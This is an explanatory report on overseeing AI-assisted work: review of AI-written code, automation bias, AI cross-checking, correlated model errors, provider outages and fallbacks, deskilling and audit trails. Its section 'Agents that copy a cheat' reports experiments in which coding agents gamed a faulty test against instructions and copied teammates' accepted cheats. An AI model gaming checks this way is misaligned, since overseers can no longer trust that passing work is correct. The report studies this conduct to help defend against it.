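In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Other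 things changed at the company too, so the researchers put AI's own effect between a 1.5-fold and a 2.09-fold increase.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later about 310. People commented on roughly 65 of those, up from 39, so they did more reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

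The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, although one would expect many more faults to get through. This is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up, because a reversal happens only after someone notices a fault. The number of reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests, but the company's records don't show whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

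*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes but published only 30% more releases. The paper attributes the gap to the stages people still handle, including review.

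Reviewers may therefore be holding back some poor code. But the lines of code written rose about 17-fold, so each release could also contain far more code than anyone used to check at once. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether released software got worse, because they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

#### The survey evidence on stability

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Those who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but also more instability, which DORA measures by how many releases need an immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. A year earlier, heavier AI use had also gone with more instability, but with slower delivery.

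The survey relies on what people said about their own teams in mid-2025, and 61% of them never used AI as an agent. It therefore provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026, and it can't show that AI caused the instability. The 2025 survey appears to be DORA's latest evidence on stability. DORA's May 2026 report dealt with return on investment, according to *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), and the group's leader was still presenting the 2025 findings in *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a conference talk published that October.

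The conflict between DORA and He and colleagues may arise partly because they count different things. DORA counts urgent repairs of every kind, whereas He and colleagues count reversals, which only undo an earlier change. A developer with an AI tool may find it quicker to write a fix than to undo the faulty change, which would raise DORA's measure without changing the share of reversals. The rapid growth in bug fixes at He and colleagues' company fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

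Neither study establishes that an AI-assisted change is more likely to fail than a handwritten one. There is stronger evidence that people check less of each change. In the pull requests that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses, comments per 1,000 lines fell by about half from early 2024, for both handwritten and AI-written code. People reviewed about 80% of the handwritten changes, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably produce it. Operators of fleets of agents had fewer than 30% of their changes reviewed, but the rate for the same group was only about 50% before agents were in use, so the tools don't fully explain the low rate.

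Firms that sell tools for measuring software teams describe similar trends, but they profit when managers worry about these trends. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 98% more merged pull requests but no improvement in organisation-wide delivery. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) mentions growing concern about failure rates and the size of changes.

A company can also spend more on catching faults after release. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback (returning to an earlier version). In the example above, a quick rollback would not reduce the 1.5 faults a week, but each fault would affect customers for minutes instead of days.

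### People who approve AI output

Reviewers can miss errors because they have too little time, but also because they trust the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission and omission. A clerk makes an error of commission by paying a refund because an AI agent wrongly recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged receipt because the agent didn't flag it.

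Researchers measure automation bias by having people decide alone, showing them the machine's answer, and counting how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, explains that this separates automation bias from other errors of thinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

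Those rates are low, but the experiment's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In an approval queue like the refund desk's, the clerk sees the agent's decision straight away. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research which found that people rely less on a machine when they decide first. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took a little extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. A refund screen that lets a clerk approve a refund with one click but requires a written reason to refuse one would therefore encourage clerks to let mistakes through.

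Some of this research probably exaggerates automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. But a clerk processing hundreds of refunds a day may behave more like the online workers, with less reason to think hard about each case than a doctor has with a difficult one.

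The refund desk also shows why approval is hard to supervise. A clerk who spends one minute on each draft handles 480 in an eight-hour shift, and if the agent is wrong 1% of the time, about five of those drafts are mistakes. A clerk who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, so their accuracy record looks excellent. The bank can measure how many errors its clerks catch by planting some. If a supervisor adds 100 wrong drafts to the queue, with the payments blocked, and the clerks catch 50, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. At 50%, the desk lets through 50 wrong refunds a day, five times as many as at the 90% catch rate assumed earlier.

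Explanations are a popular but unreliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can make people rely on AI even more, but that they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, if an AI refuses a claim because "the claim came on day 75 and the limit is 60", a clerk can check the reason in seconds, whereas "the pattern of spending looks unusual" may sound convincing but gives the clerk nothing to check.

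The AI can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, so that people decide for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that withholding answers reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives (missed conditions). A bank that withheld answers this way would need to count wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately.

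### A division of labour that worked

The best evidence that people and AI can check well together comes from the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

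Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The share missed therefore fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. False alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown that radiologists did 44% less reading, with the average examination going from about two readings to a little over one.

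Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of cancers detected at screening is not enough to show a benefit, because it includes cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that screening with AI is at least as safe as reading by two radiologists, and good but less certain evidence that it finds more of the cancers that would cause harm.

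This was possible partly because the AI did not create more work to check. The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend, whereas at He and colleagues' company the technology that reviewed the code also produced much more of it. Another reason is that many screening programmes already have two radiologists interpret each examination independently, with a consensus conference where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Swedish programme could drop the second reading of lower-risk images and still have a person look at every one.

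The question is also the same for every image. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, so researchers can count misses that nobody noticed at the time. Few companies follow up this thoroughly on the code or refunds they approve.

The software also makes somewhat different mistakes from people. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers that emerged after a screening found nothing. The AI had correctly marked 16 of them (35%) and had marked the wrong place in another 11. The sample is small and the scans were three-dimensional, but the result suggests that the software can flag some cancers that radiologists overlook.

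Even this arrangement depends on the software version. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This improvement also changes which examinations get a second reader.

A bank could copy the Swedish method by having its agent score each refund for risk and sending the riskiest tenth to two clerks. The bank would first have to show that the scores identify the mistakes, which the agents' stated confidence often failed to do in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

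### When a second model helps

AI reviewers are cheap and don't get tired, so companies increasingly use one model to check another. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer model read it without running it and returned a final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
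|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Review greatly improved the weaker model's code, but it either had no effect on the stronger model's code or made it worse. The best pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude Opus 4.7 alone and cost about twice as much per problem. A company in this position would do better to have the stronger model write the code.

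The filter formula needs another term to allow for damage. If $e$ is the share of items that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the checker puts right, and $s$ the share of good items that it spoils, then

$$\text{errors after checking} = \text{output} \times \left[e(1-c) + (1-e)s\right].$$

GPT-5.5 spoiled 13 of Claude's 106 correct solutions, so $s$, the share of correct work that the reviewer spoils, was about 12%. Much smaller values do harm when the original work is good. The bank's agent gets 9,900 of 10,000 daily refund decisions right. A reviewer that corrected all 100 mistakes but spoiled 1% of the good decisions would introduce 99 new ones, so the bank would have almost as many errors as before. The same applies to people who reject good advice. It is safer for a reviewer to raise an objection than to overwrite the work. A test, or a person who looks at the original evidence,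 can then settle the objection.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many of 150 planted errors reviewers found in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from using a different model. Using a cheaper, weaker model from another company was no better than having Claude review its own work.

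Song worked alone and could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, which makes this kind of review useful as an extra check but a poor substitute for tests that run the code.

#### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI reviewers can fail on the same cases, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and they fail independently, 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, 12% get past both.

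Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were more accurate. Checking one of the best models against another may therefore provide less of a second opinion than their separate brands suggest.

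*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote missed it on some questions because most of the other models chose the same attractive wrong answer.

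A common safeguard is for a company to ask two models the same question and send the case to a person if they disagree. If the models give the same wrong answer in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, this comparison catches only 13% of those cases. A check against a source other than a model, such as the text of the law or the bank's record of the transaction, avoids this weakness unless that source is also wrong.

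### Agents that copy a cheat

Checking gets harder when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

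Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The filter formula assumes a fixed error rate, but here a cheat that passed the check raised the rate among the agents that saw it.

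Rejecting a cheat did not always stop the next agent from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and passed only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agent could still see the rejected cheat in the record, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. If the reviewer caught those copies equally well, fewer than one would get through on average, so a check this good would still protect the final product. An 80% catch rate would be much riskier, because the chance of accepting at least one of five cheats would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, and an accepted cheat would encourage other agents to cheat.

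The reviewer recognised nearly every cheat, even though it was the same model as the workers. Reviewers found Song's planted errors much harder to spot, probably because an ordinary mistake can look less suspicious than code written to match one particular test.

Cheating also carried over to a second problem when the agent stayed in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

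The results vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every agent in the experiments faced a test it could not honestly pass, and in most cases the first cheat was planted. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads once it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary work.

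Warnings worked much better before the shared record marked a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent told its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record already marked the cheat as accepted. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents cannot tailor their code to them. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but these experiments have not tested that.

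## What happens when the AI service itself fails

Reviewers and tests can catch an AI tool's wrong answers, but they don't help when the tool gives no answer. Most organisations rent their models, so their software sends each request over the internet to a provider's data centre, through an interface called an API. When the provider's service fails, any work that depends on it stops unless the organisation has another way of doing it.

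### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages within 80 minutes of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once, though single outages are common. The start times for Claude and Grok below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All times are Pacific.

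| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | Fix applied at 8:17, incident closed at 9:55 | A routing error |

Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never reported an outage, as Schoon (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*.

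The Claude and Grok outages probably had the same cause. Their makers are rivals, but Anthropic had announced in May that it would serve Claude subscribers from Colossus 1, a SpaceX supercomputer, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, but the times on status pages are too approximate for that gap to mean much.

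The evidence does not extend to ChatGPT. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different explanation, a routing error. People who left Claude and Grok may have added to the load on ChatGPT, though a routing error can happen without extra load. Xinhua found that, by the next day, no public information had confirmed a cause common to all three services.

OpenAI's failure could reasonably have been a coincidence. Pingoru (2026), a website that tracks providers' incident reports, lists 66 incidents affecting OpenAI's API between April and September. If incidents start at random times at that rate, the chance of at least one starting during Grok's outage is about 5%. This estimate is rough, because the incidents differ greatly in size and the September failure hit ChatGPT and Codex. But with several providers each having dozens of incidents a year, some will overlap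 by chance.

### What providers publish and what they promise

Anthropic's published availability rose from a low level during 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gave the first figure below and called it substandard for business use. The other figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| 90 days up to | Availability of Claude's API | Downtime in those 90 days |
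|---|---|---|
| Late April | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| 10 June | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| 26 August | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |

Even in the best of these periods, about 4,900 of the refund desk's requests would have arrived while the API was down. Anthropic also posted incidents on ten of the 15 days to 26 August, though many of the incidents affected only certain models.

OpenAI (2026) reported much higher availability for December 2025 to March 2026, at 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because they cover different months and OpenAI averages over all models, customer tiers and kinds of error. If a provider ran ten equally busy models and one failed for ten hours, such an average would show one hour of downtime, but a bank that used only that model would have lost service for all ten hours. OpenAI warns that an individual customer's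 availability may differ.

OpenAI also had a worse summer than winter. On 23 July, some users had errors over six hours and 42 minutes. A complete outage of that length would use up more than seven years of the downtime allowed by 99.99% availability. According to Pingoru, OpenAI's API had at least one open incident for 54% of the hours in June, 40% in July and 1% in August. An open incident may concern one minor feature, so those shares greatly overstate the downtime. The bank would learn more by counting how many of its own requests got a usable answer in time, although that count would not show whether answers were getting worse while the service stayed up.

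Contracts generally promise less than the best published figures:

- OpenAI commits to 99.9% for enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance on one specific model version, as described in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*.
- Google commits to 99.5% a month for designated Gemini models, in Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*.
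- Amazon sells reserved capacity with a 99.5% target, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) offered first for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Anthropic's standard service comes with "best-effort availability". Anthropic's *Service tiers* also describes a priority tier with a 99.5% target, but Anthropic no longer sells it and the tier excludes the newest models.

A downtime allowance of 0.5% comes to 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, during which about 1,500 refund requests would arrive. A provider that misses its commitment typically owes the customer only a credit. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, the credit is a percentage of what the customer paid for the service in the affected region that month. If the bank paid $20,000 and the credit were 10%, it would get $2,000 off its bill, regardless of how much the outage had cost it.

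### What a second provider adds

A provider with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year. If the bank can switch instantly to a second provider that is equally good and completely independent, it loses service only when both are down:

$$0.005 \times 0.005 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx 13 \text{ minutes a year}.$$

That figure is an average. If each outage lasted two hours, both providers would be down at the same time for about an hour once every four or five years.

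The calculation changes a great deal if some outages hit both providers. Let $u$ be the share of time that each provider is down, and let $\beta$ be the share of that downtime that comes from a cause common to both. The share of time for which both are down is then

$$U = \beta u + \big[(1-\beta)u\big]^2.$$

The first term covers the shared failures and the second covers the coincidences. At 99.5% availability, the first term dominates even when $\beta$ is small:

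| Share of downtime with a common cause ($\beta$) | Both providers down in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

With $\beta$ at 10%, a second provider still removes nine-tenths of the downtime, but the bank is down 21 times as long as it would be if the providers failed independently. A third provider exposed to the same common causes would save only 11 more minutes, while halving $\beta$ would save more than two hours. Once the bank has two providers, it should therefore look for what they share before paying for a third.

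The 10% is an assumption. Measuring $\beta$ would take years of outage records, because shared failures are rare and providers often don't identify the supplier at fault. Until someone has those records, the bank can at least trace what each of its providers depends on.

### Where common causes arise

Shared buildings and networks are the most obvious reason an AI service and its backup might fail together. Claude and Grok both used computers around Memphis, so a bank that used Grok as its backup for Claude may not have had two independent suppliers. OpenAI attributes the incident of 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After service had begun to recover, the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic caused a second wave of disruption. Any other company's model that relied on the same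 network equipment could have gone down too.

A provider's models also share services. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that serves all Gemini models, and customers had errors with several generations of Gemini for almost two hours, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). OpenAI reports that on 25 July, an incompatible update to an internal service that handles logins and other tasks disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex together. Keeping an older model from the same company as a backup would not have helped much in either case.

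It can be hard to tell which model a product uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If two software firms each picked one of the three at random, they would have a one in three chance of picking the same one. A bank might therefore buy its refund agent from one firm and its backup from another, and lose both when a single model fails. Models from different companies can also share errors, so a backup that keeps running may still repeat the first model's mistakes.

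Buying access to the same model from two providers gives partial protection against outages. Anthropic, for example, lists Claude as available through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as directly. A customer with a second provider could keep using Claude during a login failure on Anthropic's own website, but a fault in the model itself would affect every provider.

An agent also needs data from other systems. When Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November, the connector that gives Claude access to a user's mail and calendar returned errors on many requests for more than 24 hours, although Claude itself was mostly working. The refund agent also depends on other systems: the account database, the rules file and the payment system. If any of those fails, both the agent and its backup have to stop.

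Switching providers can itself spread an outage. A backup plan that would work for one customer might fail if all of a large provider's customers switch to the same backup at once. The extra requests may overload it, much as traffic from failed gateways overwhelmed the remaining ones at Microsoft.

### Losing access without a breakdown

A customer can lose access to an AI service that is still working for everyone else. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes its usage limits as maximums, not guaranteed capacity, and on most accounts requests stop when the customer reaches a monthly spending cap. Suppose the bank sets its cap to cover 310,000 refund decisions, enough for an ordinary 31-day month. If a merchant's bankruptcy doubles daily claims from the 16th, the bank reaches the cap at the end of the 23rd and has no agent for the last eight days of the month, while claims are still double the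 usual number.

Limits can also stop customers who haven't reached them. In October 2026 Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limit, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that in June Codex wrongly rejected requests with the error code that normally means a customer has sent too many. A program that receives this code usually waits and tries again, which could delay the switch to a backup for hours if the limit isn't the real problem.

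Providers also retire old models. On 24 March 2026, Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI release notes* (2026) announced the end of several versions of Google's Imagen image generator and advised customers to move by 30 June, 98 days later, to avoid disruption. The recommended replacement was a Gemini model, not a newer Imagen. If the refund agent's model had a similar deadline and clerks could check 100 decisions a day, they could check about 9,800 in that time. If they found no mistakes, that would be enough to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, but not fewer than one in 10,000.

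A supplier's policy can also end access. After his company leased the Memphis computers to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that it reserved the right to take them back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. It is also a risk for Anthropic's customers, whose contracts are with Anthropic and who may not know about the lease.

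Governments have also interrupted access. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. Data centre failures usually end within hours, so a fallback built for them may be far too small for a month-long dispute.

### Ways to keep working

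#### Queue the work

The simplest fallback is to store requests and process them when the service returns. This suits refunds, since most customers can wait a few hours, but it doesn't suit a control room that needs a forecast now.

If requests are queued during an outage, the agent needs spare capacity to clear them afterwards. A three-hour outage leaves about 1,250 refund requests waiting. If the agent can handle 500 requests an hour and 417 new ones arrive each hour, it can clear only 83 old ones an hour and takes 15 hours to catch up. If it can handle twice its normal load, it catches up in three hours. The provider's usage limits may determine how quickly the agent can clear the queue.

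Queues can also cause double payments. Suppose the agent pays a customer and the connection fails before the queue records the payment. The request still looks unfinished, so the agent pays again when service returns. To prevent this, the bank can give each request a unique number and have the payment system refuse any request whose number matches one it has already paid. The bank should also spread its retries over time, because a recovering service can fail again if thousands of its customers retry at once.

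#### Use simpler software

A short conventional program can handle the easy cases. For example, it could pay any claim under $50 that arrives within 60 days and matches a transaction. If 60% of claims fit that description, 167 an hour remain.

Someone has to update the program whenever the bank changes its refund rules. The program is also easier to exploit than the agent, since a fraudster who notices an outage can submit many $49 claims. A daily cap on each customer's refunds would limit that loss.

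#### Switch provider

A second provider can in principle take over all the work, but it costs the most to prepare. The bank needs a contract, connections to its databases and instructions that suit the second model. It also has to test the second model, because the first model's test results don't carry over.

The bank could run that test gradually by sending 1% of ordinary requests, 100 a day, to the second provider and having clerks check the decisions. After 30 days it would have 3,000 checked decisions, enough to support the one-in-1,000 claim if none was wrong. Sending requests every day would also reveal expired passwords and changed interfaces before an emergency. At five minutes each, the checks would take a little over eight hours a day, or about one extra clerk every day of the year.

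Capacity is harder to secure. A rarely used backup account may have low usage limits, and other customers will be requesting more capacity at the same time. Reserving capacity avoids this problem, but OpenAI charges $750 a day, or about $274,000 a year, for one unit of GPT-5.5 on its scale tier. If each refund request used 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text providers use to measure usage) and the model wrote little, one unit would probably be enough for the refund desk.

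The switch can also fail. Many outages are partial. For example, 30% of requests might fail, or answers might take two minutes instead of two seconds. Someone has to decide in advance what failure rate triggers the switch. If the switch works for only 95% of the first provider's downtime, the desk loses 2.2 hours a year from failed switches alone, ten times the 13 minutes of downtime expected with two independent providers.

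#### Return to people

Clerks can still decide claims when the model is down, but the bank may not have enough of them. A clerk who needs one minute to approve the agent's draft might need five to decide the same claim without it. At 417 claims an hour, the bank needs about seven clerks at a time to approve drafts, but 35 to decide every claim by hand. Seven clerks working without the agent would get through 84 claims an hour, about a fifth of the total.

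The fallbacks work better together. If simple software pays the easy 60% of claims and seven clerks work on the rest, the queue grows by about 83 claims an hour. After a three-hour outage, the desk has about 250 claims waiting instead of 1,250. This works only if the clerks can still decide claims by themselves and their tools work without the agent. Switching the agent off for an afternoon tests both conditions, and some financial regulators expect such tests anyway.

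### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

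The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
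| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive and less motivated when they work without them.

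The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed over the winter could have lowered the rate. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that these tools raise detection, yet doctors using AI in this study found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Workload or a change in patients would explain a fall in examinations both with and without AI. Lost skill could also explain it, if doctors searched less carefully even with the software running. The gap of about three points between the first and last rows is also small enough to be chance. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but weak evidence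 of how large the loss is or how quickly it happens.

If the effect is real, it is a problem for plans to keep people in reserve. These doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, which gave them far more practice than the refund clerks would get from 44 hours of outages a year. Occasional drills might keep the clerks familiar with the screens and rules but not alert to forged receipts.

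The bank can measure whether its clerks are getting worse at deciding claims by hand. Before the agent goes live, it could record their accuracy on about 900 claims as a baseline, then repeat the test every few months with the agent switched off. With samples of that size, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 2%.

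## What an audit of an AI system can establish

An audit is an examination of a system by people who neither built it nor run it. A bank might commission one after a customer complains about a refused refund, or before it lets its AI agent work unattended. The auditors may try to answer any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
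|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Records made at the time |
| Why did it do that? | Repeated runs with one input changed and, less reliably, the agent's written reasoning |
| How well does it perform? | Decisions that someone has checked independently, preferably a random sample of live ones |
| Does the organisation manage it properly? | Policies, named owners, past investigations and interviews with staff |

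A good audit result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A bank may have excellent procedures but run an inaccurate agent, or its agent may be accurate but leave too few records for anyone to explain its occasional mistakes.

### Records of what an agent did

Suppose a customer writes on 14 September to ask for $240 back because a hotel charged her twice. The agent refuses and tells her that the claim is too late. To reconstruct that decision from the audit trail, an outsider needs seven kinds of record:

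| Record | What it holds for this claim |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and attachments |
| Retrieved data | A transaction record with two dates (booked 10 July, charged 18 July), and the current rules file, which allows claims for 60 days after the charge |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version number, as well as the product name |
| Settings | A temperature of zero, and the version of the bank's standing instructions then in use |
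| Tool calls | Look up the transaction, read the rules, count the days since 10 July, refuse the claim |
| Permissions | Authority to refuse any claim and to pay up to $1,000 |
| Approvals | None, because the agent acted alone |

The claim came 58 days after the charge, so it was in time. The agent counted from the booking date instead, got 66 days and refused the claim. The records show that the database had the right date and the rules file was current, so the error was the agent's. If the bank had kept only the customer's message and the agent's reply, an auditor could not have ruled out a wrong date in the database or an outdated rules file, each of which would need a different fix.

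The bank has to save the retrieved data as it stood at the time. If it saves only a link to the transaction record and someone later edits that record, the original evidence is lost. Storage costs little, since 10,000 claims a day at 5,000 tokens each (about 20 kilobytes of text) fill about 73 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the records contain customers' complaints and spending. The bank must limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them, and some laws set a minimum period.

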